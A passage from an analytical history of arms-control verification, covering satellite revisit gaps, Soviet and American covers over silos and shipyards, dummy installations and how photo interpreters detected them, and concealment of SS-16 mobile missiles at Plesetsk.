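Timing was only part of the reason for the surprise. *India able to evade satellites* (Diamond, 1998) reports that earlier pictures had shown nothing unusual, so no imagery analyst responsible for India was on alert when the first clear signs appeared the night before the test. The National Security Archive concludes that satellite pictures could have given warning, but nobody analyzed them in time. Clark cites reports that the satellites were concentrating on Chandipur, a missile range where India had staged a diversion, and gave Pokhran little or no coverage. These accounts are hard to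 reconcile completely, but they agree that the United States was not paying enough attention to the site, either because its satellites were aimed mainly elsewhere or because nobody read the pictures in time.

The official inquiry under Admiral David Jeremiah found the same problem on a larger scale. *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (Best, 1998) reports its finding that the agencies were collecting more pictures than they could examine.

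### How short the gaps have become

Revisit time is the interval between two chances to image the same place. A rough average follows from the geometry already given. The circle of latitude at 56 degrees north is about 22,400 kilometers around. If N satellites each cross it c times a day under usable conditions, and each can photograph a strip W kilometers wide, the number of chances per day is

N × c × W / 22,400.

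An optical satellite has about 15 or 16 daylight crossings a day. A radar satellite can also use its night crossings, for a total of about 30. The sizes of the two modern fleets below are round numbers, comparable to the larger commercial constellations of 2025 and 2026. Their satellites can turn to look sideways, so each can reach a strip much wider than a single picture.

| Satellites | Strip within reach | Chances per day at 56° N | Average revisit time |
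|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Corona | 190 km | 0.14 | 7 days |
| 1 Hexagon | 555 km | 0.40 | 2.5 days |
| 10 commercial optical | 1,000 km | 6.7, in daylight | 3.6 hours |
| 40 commercial radar | 700 km | 37.5 | 38 minutes |

Someone hiding work from satellites needs long gaps between passes, which an average doesn't show. Thomson's five satellites made about 13.6 passes a day over Pokhran, or one every 106 minutes on average. If passes arrived at random at that rate, about 2.5 gaps a day would exceed three hours, close to the two he usually found. The same calculation for the 40 radar satellites gives one such gap about every three days. An operator who spaced the satellites evenly could eliminate these gaps.

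Short jobs would still be possible, since about three-quarters of the random gaps would last longer than ten minutes. But with so many satellites, crews following Sozinov's procedure would lose five hours a day if they stopped for eight minutes at each of 37 or 38 passes. An activity that must run for weeks, such as training a large AI model, could not fit between passes.

These figures count opportunities to take an image, and not every opportunity produces one. Clouds block the optical satellites, and a commercial radar satellite images only a small part of the strip it can reach, usually because someone has requested it. A monitor would have to order images of the site at irregular times, and have enough analysts or software to examine them before the next shift of workers cleared up the site.

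## Covers and nets over silos, and covered construction

Builders cannot fit weeks of work into the gaps between satellite passes, so they need a cover that stays in place to hide it. In the 1970s the Soviet Union and the United States both put covers over missile silos and built submarines indoors, and each complained about the other. Their disputes over silos led to SALT II's strictest rule on concealment.

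### What an analyst loses

An analyst still knows where a silo is after a roof is built over it, but cannot see the details needed to check the limits: the size of the shaft, the type of missile and the stage of the work.

The Interim Agreement limited the enlargement of a silo to 10 to 15 percent, but the negotiators did not make clear whether this applied to depth or width alone or to both. Increasing only the depth by 15 percent adds 15 percent to the volume, while increasing both by 15 percent adds 52 percent. Paul Nitze, a member of the American team, said that the 15 percent applied to one dimension or to some combination of the two, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), a critical study from a conservative research institute in Washington. Henry Kissinger, the Secretary of State, told President Gerald Ford in March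 1975 that the two sides had never fully defined the limit, according to the minutes of the National Security Council (1975).

This mattered because the Soviet Union was replacing its SS-11 missile with the SS-19, which had about 50 percent more volume. Carl Duckett of the CIA told Ford that in some cases Soviet builders had deepened the silos by 15 percent. Kissinger recalled that Brezhnev had denied every method of enlarging them except digging deeper. The American government disliked the missile but concluded that the silos were within the limit. Analysts would have found that conclusion much harder to reach if roofs had covered the shafts during the work, because they could not have ruled out widening.

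The agreement also barred each side from converting launchers for light missiles, such as the SS-11, into launchers for heavy ones. Sidney Graybeal, the first American commissioner in Geneva, explained in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) that the limit on silo dimensions kept the heavy SS-9 out of an SS-11 silo but did not keep out the SS-19. Measuring the shaft could therefore rule out an SS-9 but not identify an SS-19. To do that, an analyst would want to see the missile or its handling equipment while the silo was open, and a cover at that moment would hide both.

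The stage of the work mattered because several rules depended on dates. The ban on new fixed launchers exempted those already under construction on 1 July 1972, so a roof over a half-dug shaft could leave an analyst unsure whether the shaft was legal. A country also had four months from the start of a new submarine's sea trials to finish dismantling the old land-based launchers that the submarine's missiles replaced. The procedures of the Standing Consultative Commission (1974) required crews to remove a silo's doors, launch tube and other equipment, then leave the shaft open for six months before filling it with earth. The two governments had no such specific rule for a silo under construction or modernization.

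### The American complaint of 1975

Soviet concealment around strategic weapons programs increased substantially during 1974, according to a July 1979 State Department paper reprinted by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. The concealment did not prevent the United States from checking compliance with the 1972 agreements, but American officials feared that it would if it kept spreading. They raised the matter at a special session of the Standing Consultative Commission, which ran from 28 January to 13 February 1975.

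In *SALT Compliance*, the White House aide James Connor (1976) forwarded a Pentagon paper that gives three examples of Soviet concealment. Soviet crews were hiding activity at missile test ranges, probably tests of a new mobile missile. They had also covered equipment at a missile defense test range, and they were covering hull sections of missile submarines under construction.

Kissinger (1975), in *Meeting of the National Security Council*, gave Ford a longer list of concealment measures, including canvas and netting over launch pads and equipment at the Plesetsk and Kapustin Yar test ranges, and shed-like covers over railroad spurs at a missile factory. The Americans asked Moscow to stop the concealment at the two test ranges, at the Sary Shagan missile-defense range and at the Severodvinsk shipyards on the White Sea.

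The Soviet delegation replied that none of the American examples violated either agreement and that concealment was not expanding. In at least one case it claimed it could not find the activity in question. It argued that the Interim Agreement did not apply to test ranges. It also said that Soviet submarine yards were following past practice and that American yards used covers extensively too.

American officials privately conceded part of this. Duckett told Ford that nets like those in the photographs had been in place before 1972, so Moscow could say it had not changed its practices. Kissinger pointed out that the United States also built its submarines in sheds. James Schlesinger, the Secretary of Defense, thought the concealment violated the spirit of the agreement, but he was content to call the cases ambiguous in testimony to Congress.

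One site they discussed had a net over a revetment, a protective wall around equipment. Soviet crews had since removed the net, and Ford asked what it had hidden. Duckett answered that only a revetment was there, because whatever had been under the net was movable.

By early March, intelligence reports indicated that the Soviet Union might already have cut back on concealment. In April the Americans concluded that some of the practices had stopped and that concealment no longer appeared to be expanding. They closed the discussion and said they would keep watching.

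That conclusion was limited, since concealment could have stopped growing but remained above its 1973 level. The Heritage Foundation asked whether some of it was continuing. The American government published no count of covers for any year, so outsiders could not check the trend. The complaint is a likely reason for the cutback, which came within weeks of it, but some of the tests may also have ended.

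### The shelters over Minuteman silos

The Soviet Union, for its part, complained about the shelters that American contractors put over Minuteman ICBM silos. From 1962 to 1972 the contractors used shelters of 300 or 700 square feet (28 or 65 square meters) to keep out the weather during construction and modernization. Around 1973 they began using prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet (250 square meters) for a program to strengthen the silos against attack. The work included welding and concrete curing, which needed controlled conditions. Four to twelve of these shelters were up at any time, and each stayed over its silo for ten days to four weeks, depending on the weather.

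Moscow first objected to the shelters through diplomatic channels in 1973. Brezhnev complained to Ford about them at Vladivostok, and the Soviet delegation raised them again at the special session in January 1975. The Americans replied that the shelters were only for protection from the weather. They offered to modify the shelters, but as part of an arrangement to settle other compliance questions.

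Kissinger was uneasy about the shelters and told Ford that "all hell would break loose" if the Americans saw the Soviets doing the same thing. Graybeal later told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that he considered the complaint about the shelters the only real and legitimate one the Soviets had made.

The United States could claim that the shelters were an existing practice, but their growth weakened that claim. General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Ford that the contractors had "used them forever" and that the shelters got bigger as the program went along. The new ones were almost four times the size of the largest old ones. If a Soviet shipyard had replaced its building hall with one that much larger, Washington would probably have called that a change of practice.

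Brown also said the problem could be fixed for about $750,000 if contractors took the roofs off in daylight and good weather, which would leave the silos open for 12 hours a day. The roofs would then have been on mostly at night or in bad weather, when satellites could photograph little anyway.

In early 1977 the United States chose to reduce the shelters' size by almost half. The Soviet Union said the smaller ones still hindered its satellites, and the dimensions support this. A square shelter of 2,700 square feet is about 16 meters on a side, and one half that size is about 11 meters. Either would hide a shaft 5 meters across and some of the work around it. Even the old 300-square-foot shelter, at a little over 5 meters on a side, could have covered such a shaft. The smaller shelters exposed more of the surrounding ground, but a satellite still could not measure the silo beneath them.

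The American argument was stronger on scale. Twelve shelters covered only about 1 percent of the 1,054 land-based launchers the United States had when the Interim Agreement took effect, and each came off within about a month. But contractors were altering the silo during that month, so pictures from before and after could not fully replace the missing ones.

Washington maintained that it had always complied and did not need to do more. In November 1978 the Soviet delegation said that the shelters made it even harder to distinguish the launchers of Minuteman II, which carried one warhead, from those of Minuteman III, which carried several. This mattered because SALT II would limit missiles with multiple warheads separately. The United States stopped using the shelters in May 1979. Brown had expected the construction program to last until 1982, so the shelters seem to have been more of a convenience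 than a necessity. Fred Iklé, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, had told Ford in 1975 that the country could do without them.

### The net over a test silo

In early 1977 American analysts saw a large net over an ICBM silo that crews were converting at a Soviet test range. The United States first raised the issue in the SALT II negotiations, where the delegations were already discussing deliberate concealment. It argued that such a cover could impede verification of the limit on silo dimensions and reduce the trust on which arms control depended.

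Moscow held that the Interim Agreement did not apply to the activity. This position had some basis, because a test silo is not part of the deployed force. But the statements attached to the agreement barred a significant increase in the number of test launchers and allowed construction or conversion at test ranges only for testing and training. Analysts also had a practical interest in test silos. A new design was likely to appear at a test range before it reached the missile fields, and from its measurements they would know what to look for there.

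Soviet crews later removed the net, although Moscow did not change its legal position. The Heritage Foundation suspected that they removed it because they already had the test results they needed. Without a date for the removal, this is hard to rule out. The foundation also argued that a party that covers something should have to prove that the activity underneath is legal. Under the 1972 ban, the accuser instead had to argue that a cover was deliberate and impeded verification.

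### From two disputes to one rule

By 1977 the Soviet Union and the United States were each objecting to the other's silo covers while defending their own. The Soviet cover was a net over one silo, and the American covers were shelters over Minuteman silos. That year the two governments explicitly confirmed that neither should cover ICBM silos with shelters that impeded verification. The United States cited this as its reason for making the Minuteman shelters smaller, but the two sides then disagreed about whether the smaller shelters met the standard.

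After the last Minuteman shelters came down, the negotiators recorded the shared view in SALT II as an understanding attached to Article XV. Each side had already removed the silo cover that the other had complained about, so the rule required little further change from either, though the State Department paper does not describe this as a trade.

The understanding ruled out two justifications that both governments had used for shelters, bad weather and long-standing practice. But it still applied only to shelters that "impede verification", and the two sides had just failed to agree on when a shelter did that. A small roof, or one left up for a few days, could have restarted the dispute.

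Graybeal told the senators that the United States had been smart not to define "deliberate concealment" too precisely, because general wording made later Soviet actions easier to challenge and helped protect intelligence sources and methods. The silo rule was a reasonable compromise. It applied specifically to silos, where covers would most hinder monitoring, but left the monitor free to argue about how much cover was too much.

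### Submarine halls and factory sheds

The new rule did not apply to submarine yards. The Heritage Foundation described reports that the Soviets had put canvas and planking over large parts of the facilities where they assembled and refitted missile submarines, especially the new Delta class. It placed the yard at Severomorsk, on the Kola Peninsula, but Kissinger's memorandum names Severodvinsk. The memorandum is the better source because Kissinger was summarizing a complaint his own government had just made. The foundation also reported similar covers at Khabarovsk, in the Soviet Far East.

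The exemption for current practices protected this work because both navies had long worked under cover. Kissinger told Ford that the exemption allowed the United States, for example, to keep overhauling submarines in covered facilities. Washington could still object that some of the canvas at Severodvinsk was new, but it could hardly demand that Soviet yards stop working under cover when American yards did the same.

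A submarine hall also hid less of what the agreement limited than a silo cover did. The agreement limited the number of submarines and their launchers, and every submarine had to leave its hall to be of any use. Analysts could then photograph the hatches over its missile tubes, so a hall could delay the counting of a working submarine but not prevent it. Under the commission's procedures, a replacement submarine counted from the start of its sea trials, defined as the day it first operated under its own power away from the port where it was built or fitted out.

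The count could still be wrong for a while. Once the Soviet Union had more than 740 submarine launchers, each additional one had to replace an older launcher. In 1975 American intelligence expected Moscow to report 6 launchers over this threshold, but Moscow reported 23. The analysts had pointed out beforehand that one more submarine might have begun trials, and they later confirmed the Soviet figure. Soviet crews had already begun dismantling 34 old launchers, so the higher number was not a violation.

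One obscure limit did depend on what was inside the halls. The procedures of the Standing Consultative Commission barred each side from building more replacement submarines at once than its normal schedule called for, based on past or present practice. Checking this directly would have required counting unfinished hulls. Analysts could estimate the number from the rate at which submarines came out, but only after the yard had built them.

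The rules for scrapping submarines were much stricter. Crews had to work in the open, at yards that built and repaired submarines, and keep the hatches of the launch tubes open throughout. They could break up the submarine, cut out its missile section or, on some older types, remove the tubes with the structure around them. Satellites could observe all three methods, so the monitor could confirm that an old submarine had lost its launchers even if it had never seen the new one being built.

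The sheds at the missile factory covered the railroad spurs where trains could pick up finished missiles. Kissinger wrote that their clear purpose was to prevent photography. He also included them among activities that had expanded over the previous year, so Moscow would have had trouble defending them under the exemption for current practices. But it hardly needed the exemption, because the Interim Agreement did not limit missile production. The sheds hid useful military information without interfering with the verification of any limit. This may be why Kissinger's account of the American request to stop concealment does not mention the factory.

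### Whether a cover has to come first

The Missile Troops' Bulletin of 1961 recommended putting up overhead cover before construction began. This advice is sound if the aim is to hide that a silo exists, because once a satellite has photographed the excavation, the other side keeps the images even if a roof is added later. A new roof over a known silo also gives analysts a reason to look again. The net at the test range and the Minuteman shelters both covered silos that the other side had already found, and both led to complaints.

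Covering a silo that satellites have photographed for years can still hide later changes, because a crew widening the shaft or installing a different missile needs the cover only during that work. The revetment is an even clearer case. American analysts knew the site and saw it again after the net came off, but the pictures did not show what had been under the net.

Early cover is not always enough either. A shipyard could build a submarine under a roof from the first hull section onward, but the other side would still count it when it went to sea. Early cover works best for something that never has to leave it and gives no other sign of its presence.

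These disputes are a biased sample, because they involve only covers that somebody noticed. If Soviet builders had hidden a silo from the first day, the United States would not have known to complain. But there is some evidence that the builders did not usually try to do this. In 1973 American analysts found Soviet crews building additional silos, which Moscow said were for launch control, at several launch sites. The silos were at existing missile fields, where the builders could expect satellites to look.

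## Dummy sites and false signals

A dummy is a false object or installation built to be mistaken for a real one. In the Second World War, Soviet forces used dummies mainly to draw fire. Beaumont mentions a false front line on the Terskiy Range in the Caucasus that absorbed considerable German firepower in 1942. He also mentions dummy aircraft and decoy fires that made German night raids on Moscow less effective. Nuclear weapons made the idea more attractive. Beaumont quotes a later Soviet discussion, which held that the more powerful the enemy's weapons were, the more important it was to have them "expended on dummy targets".

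Dummies can also be useful before a war. If an enemy counts twelve air defense sites around a city and four are false, it does not know where the real defenses are thin. Its analysts may also spend time on the false sites that they could have spent on the real ones.

How good a dummy has to be depends on who will look at it and for how long. In *Communist Defense Against Aerial Surveillance in Southeast Asia*, which the CIA declassified in 1994, Puchalla notes that a very crude replica may distract a pilot flying past at speed. To mislead someone studying a photograph, the replica has to be excellent and have the features that normally surround the real thing. Treaty monitors are even harder to fool, because they can compare this month's picture with last year's.

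### Sozinov's dummy positions

In *Problems of Camouflaging the Air Defense Forces of the Country* (1974), General Sozinov recommended dummy sites where ordinary camouflage had failed. Some air defense sites had roads and outlines too sharply defined to hide. Even if the Americans found these sites, false ones would conceal the overall arrangement of the force. Sozinov recommended dummies only in some cases, for the most important installations and groupings.

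Units were to prepare the dummy position at the same time as the real one. Sozinov did not explain why, but if the dummy came later, analysts could tell from earlier satellite photographs of the real site. The dummy also had to be far enough away that a nuclear strike near it would not destroy the real position. He gave no distance. A one-megaton explosion can wreck ordinary buildings about 7 kilometers away, so the gap would probably have been at least that large. A dummy that far away needed its own roads, which added to the cost.

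Maintaining the dummies took considerable work, so Sozinov wanted air defense units to form special camouflage groups to do it. These crews also acted out normal work during satellite passes.

Dummy sites had to produce false signals as well. Sozinov wrote that American "Ferret" satellites could determine a transmitter's signal type, purpose and location, so a dummy radar site that never transmitted would not have passed as real for long. When such a satellite approached, the unit's command post was to signal the dummy position to switch on obsolete radars while the real sites cut back transmissions. Sozinov also asked for cheap, simple simulators that could imitate several kinds of transmission over a wide band of frequencies. He called their development a burning question, so the troops presumably did not have enough of them.

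The scheme had a weakness that he did not discuss. If the dummy transmitted only while a satellite was overhead, an aircraft or ground station listening at other times would pick up signals from the real sites and none from the dummy.

The Soviet army also had standard inflatable mock-ups of combat equipment, but Sozinov advised against putting them out in peacetime. They were expensive, and someone on the ground might recognize them as fakes. A rubber launcher that looks real from 200 kilometers up may not fool a foreign attaché on a nearby road. He preferred to wait until war threatened, when there would be fewer foreigners around and less time for anyone to check.

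It is unclear how many units followed this advice. In the same article Sozinov complained that the troops still needed working mock-ups of missile equipment, aircraft and vehicles. According to Beaumont, by the early 1980s Soviet designers had produced dummies that gave off heat, light and electromagnetic energy, and ground troops had several kinds of radar reflector, including an inflatable sphere. Yet a Soviet writer of the period observed that commanders rarely used dummies in exercises. Beaumont could not tell whether they were neglecting the doctrine or saving their best methods for war.

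### How analysts recognized dummies

The best-documented cases come from North Vietnam, which defended itself with Soviet SA-2 antiaircraft missiles. Puchalla draws on photographs from drones, low-flying jets and U-2s, which often gave analysts a closer view than a satellite would have. By the bombing halt of November 1968, analysts had identified about 369 SA-2 sites. They also found dummy missiles of widely varying quality, some of them inflatable rubber. Puchalla compares one of the better dummy sites with one too crude to be effective. The dummy antiaircraft guns were more convincing, although they were only small A-shaped frames, probably wooden, with a long pole on top for a barrel. At several sites the crews partly camouflaged the false guns, since a gun left in the open would have looked suspicious.

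Analysts identified some of the best dummy aircraft by their measurements. At Hoa Lac airfield in July 1967, they found well-made delta-wing fighters, probably of wood, parked inside protective walls. They knew the size of the walls, and comparing the aircraft with them showed that the aircraft's proportions were wrong. Three months later they photographed a workshop at Bac Mai airfield where the North Vietnamese were making wings, tails and fuselages closer to the true size of a MiG. The builders were evidently improving, but they had not hidden the workshop from cameras.

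Also at Hoa Lac, someone had painted bomb craters on the runway, presumably so American pilots would think it was already out of action. The craters cast no shadows and did not fall in a normal bombing pattern. Analysts viewed two overlapping photographs together, which makes depth visible, and saw that the craters were flat. The fresh paint also reflected more light than the soil a real bomb throws up.

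One trick that did work was used in August 1964, when crews of North Vietnamese naval vessels under attack lit smoke pots to make pilots believe the vessels were already burning. Puchalla judged this quite successful. The smoke had to fool a pilot for only a few minutes and did not have to withstand a second look.

Analysts can also look for signs that a site is in use, such as worn tracks, support vehicles, warm engines and cleared snow. The Space Review describes a Soviet airfield, Aspidnoye, that American satellites photographed throughout the 1960s. It had no visible control tower, roads, hangars or fuel depot, and snow covered it every winter, which analysts took as a sign that it was not operational. Aspidnoye may well have been a real airfield that nobody used, but a dummy would also look unused unless its owner cleared the snow.

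A site can be real even if it shows no signs of activity. North Vietnamese crews moved constantly among real antiaircraft positions, so an empty one might be in use again the next week. Puchalla also describes a real radar on a mountaintop at Nui Vien that an analyst relying on tracks alone would have dismissed. No tracks led to it because helicopters had carried up the supplies, the radar and even a crane truck.

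There is much less evidence of dummies among Soviet strategic weapons. Robert Perry, who wrote the second part of Harris's *Breakout*, reported in 1976 that the Soviet Union had built dummy installations and that the United States had regularly detected them, but he named no sites. In a paper that the NRO later released, the reconnaissance specialist Amrom Katz quoted an earlier CIA report, which found that Soviet attempts to deceive cameras about strategic missiles were "infrequent and for the most part poorly contrived", although some recent efforts used more advanced techniques. Both judgments rest on the dummies that failed, because the United States would have counted a successful one as a real missile site.

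The popular story that the Soviet navy moored rubber submarines for satellites to photograph has no clear origin and is not good evidence. Russia has used dummy submarines in recent years, but they were poor imitations. Army Recognition's *Russia's wooden submarine decoy exposed by satellite images after Rostov-on-Don sinking* (2024) describes a wooden one that appeared at Sevastopol after Ukraine reported sinking the *Rostov-on-Don*. It was 56 meters long, while the real submarine was 73.8 meters. Militarnyi's *Russians draw outlines of submarines in the port of Novorossiysk* reports that British intelligence published a satellite picture of a submarine's outline painted on a pier there.

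The War Zone's *Submarine Decoy Appears On Russian Naval Base Pier* describes a decoy with a false conning tower, which would cast a shadow, unlike a flat silhouette. According to the article, a flat silhouette is unlikely to do much to confuse imaging infrared sensors, such as those that guide some of Ukraine's missiles. Paint on a pier can have the right shape but will not have the temperature pattern of a steel hull in water. These decoys may be meant to fool drone operators and missiles in their last seconds of flight, in which case it matters less that an analyst can recognize them by taking measurements.

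### Dummies under a treaty limit

A numerical limit changes what a dummy is worth, because the monitor counts a convincing false launcher as a real one. Suppose a country has R real launchers, hides H of them and builds D dummies that the monitor believes. The monitor's count is

R − H + D.

If the treaty allows L launchers, a country with R real launchers and D believable dummies appears to comply only if the number it hides, H, is at least R + D − L. If the limit is 1,000 and the country has 1,050 real launchers, it has to hide 50. If it also builds 30 believable dummies, it has to hide 80. Dummies also hurt a country that does not cheat, because each believable one counts toward the limit and takes the place of a real launcher.

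The owner could avoid this by telling the monitor which launchers were fake. But the monitor in this case was also the enemy whose warheads the dummies were meant to attract, so telling it would have made the dummies useless.

Dummies are therefore more useful for war plans than for cheating on a treaty, and Sozinov's advice is consistent with this. His dummies represented air defense sites, which the SALT agreements did not limit, so they did not count toward any ceiling. Inflatable launchers would not have counted either while they stayed in storage. A government could bring them out in a crisis, when it cared more about surviving an attack than about how many launchers the other side counted.

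A country that cheats needs to make a real launcher look like something else. Katz's favorite scheme used a light factory, a plain rectangular building 30 to 75 meters wide whose purpose analysts could not determine from above. Workers would make ordinary goods around the edges by day. At night a crew would dig a hole in the middle, remove the soil and install a missile, and the government would repeat this 500 times. The factory would be the disguise, and no treaty counts factories. Katz offered this as a thought experiment and never suggested that the Soviet Union had done it.

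The closest real case was the additional silos that Moscow said were for launch control. Perry counted about 150, finished or under construction, and called them possibly "a special kind of deception". They had doors that explosives could remove and the kind of suspension equipment used in launchers, and the Soviet Union had not dismantled its older control centers. Once the doors were on, satellite photographs could not show what was inside. Perry still thought it unlikely that crews could secretly install missiles there as long as satellites kept photographing the sites, but he worried about a long gap in coverage.

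A dummy launcher could have helped a country cheat if it was in place before the limit took effect. The Interim Agreement let each side replace certain old launchers with new ones on submarines, so a country could have traded a dummy old launcher for a real new one. But crews had to dismantle the old launcher in view of satellites, and a dummy good enough to pass this inspection would have cost nearly as much as a silo. The American complaints of the 1970s contain no sign that anyone tried it.

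### Bait and false alarms

Dummies could also protect a hidden weapon by giving analysts too much to investigate. Such a dummy only has to look suspicious, so it need not add to the count of launchers. If one real hidden site lies among 20 false ones, and analysts settle one case a week in random order, they will take 11 weeks on average to find it. Katz worried that American analysts were ready for technical deception, such as jamming and false signals, but not for a badly camouflaged site that the Soviets had left to keep them busy.

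Perry considered whether clumsy Soviet camouflage was deliberate bait and concluded that the evidence could not settle it. His simpler explanation was that Soviet officers judged American cameras by their own, inferior ones. This seems more likely, because bait is useful mainly when the monitor is already searching, and before then it may prompt a search. On the other hand, bait could easily have overwhelmed the American specialists in deception. According to Harris, the American center for interpreting reconnaissance photographs assigned one person to study Soviet deception in 1973, and by late 1976 that person had moved to other work.

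An experiment could have shown how well dummies worked. Katz proposed a contest between "hiders and finders" in 1961, and about a decade later he complained that the United States had still not held one. Perry suggested having a military unit build dummy missile-defense sites around the United States while satellite operators tried to find and identify them. The main objection had been the cost of using film on American targets, but this did not apply to the KH-11 satellite, which used no film.

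A government might also build a dummy of a forbidden launcher, wait for the complaint, and then show that the site was empty. Beaumont cites psychological research on the "false alarm effect", in which a source of warnings loses credibility when the threat does not appear. After two or three such episodes, officials might hesitate to raise a real violation. Katz thought they would hesitate anyway, because they would not want to wreck a treaty or reveal their evidence.

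SALT was a poor setting for using dummy sites to provoke false accusations. The Standing Consultative Commission met in private, so a mistaken complaint caused little public embarrassment, and the Americans could phrase it as a question. Without on-site inspection, Moscow would also have struggled to prove that a site had always been empty. A monitor can discourage this tactic by counting every apparent launcher against the limit until the owner opens it or takes it apart.

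## Hiding mobile missiles

Analysts could count silos over many months because silos do not move, but they could not count missiles on trucks this way. If a satellite photographs ten launchers near one town on Monday and eight near another on Thursday, there may be 18 launchers, or there may be only ten, eight of which have moved. An empty clearing shows only that no launcher was there when the satellite passed. Unless satellites can observe every hiding place at once, their pictures give only a minimum count, but a treaty monitor needs to know that the total does not exceed the limit.

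### What crews hid at Plesetsk

The longest argument was over the SS-16, a three-stage ICBM that the Soviets called the Temp-2S. American documents call it the SS-X-16 while it was in development. According to Missilery.info, a website that draws on Russian books about missiles, it was 18.5 meters long and had a range of 10,500 kilometers. A twelve-wheeled vehicle carried it at up to 40 kilometers an hour in a sealed canister that was also its launch tube, so crews in the field never had to expose the missile.

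Soviet crews first launched the SS-16 on 14 March 1972 from Plesetsk, a test range in the northern forests. The Interim Agreement, signed ten weeks later, did not limit mobile ICBMs.

American analysts at the National Photographic Interpretation Center (NPIC) watched the range closely in satellite pictures. NPIC's *New Activity Possibly Associated with the SS-X-16 Development Program* (1974) describes five heavily camouflaged vehicles parked in a line at the end of an abandoned grass airfield. Analysts recognized three of them as MAZ-543s, heavy trucks that carried support equipment. Canvas and netting hid the shape of the other two, but their measurements matched a MAZ-543's. Five vehicles, probably the same ones, also appeared in a clearing about 10 kilometers away.

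Crews had draped a net over another truck beside a long mound of earth, and it blended in so well that analysts doubted they could have identified it from a different picture of the same spot. But the analysts also found new revetments near the airfield, with drive-in bays for vehicles. NPIC thought these might be the first recognizable sign of a field site for a mobile ICBM.

### The notice of January 1975

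On 14 January 1975 NPIC circulated a one-page notice, *Efforts to Conceal SS-X-16 Related Activity*, to all its photo interpreters. The notice said that the attempts to hide the missile had "in themselves become" a signature of it. Its picture showed covered MAZ-543s in a clearing at Plesetsk. They looked somewhat like haystacks, so interpreters were to look for a split cab at the front. The notice was informal and gave only its writer's opinion.

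The Missile Troops' Bulletin recommended portable haystacks in 1961. Haystacks blend in on a farm, but several truck-sized ones in a clearing on a missile range are suspicious, especially if they were not there a week earlier. The cover hides the truck's details but leaves an object of about the same size where ordinary objects of that size are rare.

A net is stronger evidence of a missile vehicle when crews rarely cover other things. Suppose they put nets over 80 percent of missile vehicles and 2 percent of ordinary trucks. Seeing a net then multiplies the odds that a truck belongs to a missile unit by 40. If the odds were 1 to 20 before the analyst noticed the net, they become 2 to 1. Crews could remove the clue by covering ordinary trucks just as often, but that would take many more nets and much more work.

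The clue helped analysts find missile units, but only when the vehicles were in the open, and it did not show how many missiles the units had. Two weeks after the notice, American officials in Geneva complained about concealment at Plesetsk. Removing the nets would have taken away a useful clue but exposed the equipment underneath.

### A launcher for two missiles

In September 1974 the Soviet Union began testing the SS-20, which was developed from the SS-16 and used its first two stages. The SS-20 could reach Europe and much of Asia but not most of the United States, so the SALT agreements did not limit it. NPIC's *Imagery Analysis of SS-X-16/-20 Activity at Three Deployed SSM Complexes* (1977) concluded that the two missiles used the same ground equipment apart from the canister.

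Sharing equipment saved money, but it worried the Americans. If crews could load SS-16 canisters onto SS-20 launchers, they might turn a force that SALT did not limit into a force of ICBMs. Analysts could tell the canisters apart only by measuring them. The SS-16 canister was longer, and the section at its base that ejected the missile was shorter and wider.

SALT II therefore banned the SS-16 by name. The Soviet Union agreed not to produce, test or deploy it, and not to produce its third stage or reentry vehicle, the part that carries the warhead. A separate protocol banned the deployment of all mobile ICBM launchers until the end of 1981. The third stage was the main difference between the two missiles, but no satellite could check whether a factory had put one inside a sealed canister.

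A year after the signing, NPIC's *Soviet Mobile Missile Summary* (1980) reported that mock-up canisters at Postavy, an SS-20 base in Belorussia, matched the banned SS-16 in size and shape, while similar mock-ups at nearby Polotsk matched the SS-20. The crews at Postavy may have been practicing for the SS-16, or the builders may have used an older drawing. The mock-ups were not evidence that the base had any SS-16s.

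### Suspicion without a missile

In mid-1979, around the signing of SALT II, analysts saw signs that many troops occupied two bases at Plesetsk built for mobile missiles. The CIA's *Mobile Missile-Related Activity at Plesetsk Missile/Space Test Center SSM, USSR* (1980) describes eight groups of soldiers in formation at one base and five at the other, as well as vehicle tracks leading into garages. Crews had also hung canvas on a wooden drive-through shelter across the road from a clearing where five covered SS-16 vehicles had stood in 1974.

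The analysts called the concealment during the SS-16's development unprecedented and said it was apparently continuing. But they had no direct evidence that the bases were operational, and suggested that crews might be training or checking equipment. They were not surprised to have seen no launch equipment, because the area was often cloudy and vehicles among the conifers were almost impossible to detect. This explanation was reasonable, but it meant that images showing no missiles did little to reduce suspicion of the Soviet Union.

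American publications cited by Missilery.info estimated that 50 to 100 SS-16s were hidden near Plesetsk between 1978 and 1985. McClure (1984), an Idaho senator, alleged 100 to 200 in *Soviet Violations of Arms Control Agreements*, a list he put into the Congressional Record.

President Ronald Reagan's January 1984 report to Congress, which McClure had printed with the list, was more cautious. It gave no number and called the evidence "somewhat ambiguous", but found a "probable violation". The administration held that Moscow had a legal duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose until 1981, while ratification was pending, and only a political commitment to observe the treaty after that.

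Cleared snow soon provided more evidence. A launcher has to stand level before it can fire, so its crew lowers jacks to the ground. In April 1984, NPIC's *Probable SS-16 Mobile Missile Activity* (1984) described patches cleared of snow for these jacks at a Plesetsk base. Their distance from the launch reference point, a marked position for aligning the missile, matched the SS-16. Soldiers had also cleared snow from the reference points at four bases every winter since 1976, which suggests that the points were in use.

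In the last three months of 1984, satellites photographed all 42 launch reference points at the four bases at least once, but analysts identified no missile vehicles at any of the bases, according to NPIC's *Soviet Mobile Missile Activity 1 October-31 December 1984 Summary Report 26* (1985). The White House's *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* (1985) nevertheless repeated the finding of a probable violation in February 1985. That September, American officials still had not decided whether to raise the SS-16 at the next session of the Standing Consultative Commission, according to CIA's *SCC-XXIX Decision Document* (1985).

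The United States got its best evidence when the Soviets were removing the missiles. Gertz (1986) quoted a government report that the Soviets "probably are removing SS-16 missiles and equipment from Plesetsk". But in March 1987, *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Reagan, 1987) still said only that Moscow had "probably violated" the ban.

Later Russian accounts support the finding. According to Missilery.info, two SS-16 regiments went on combat duty at Plesetsk on 21 February 1976, the force grew to seven regiments, and the missiles came off duty in 1986. The website lists six launchers, apparently for each regiment. If so, the full force had 42 launchers, the same as the number of launch reference points NPIC was watching. The website's figures were probably not copied from the NPIC report, because the books it lists date from 1985 to 1999 and the CIA did not release the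 report until 2010.

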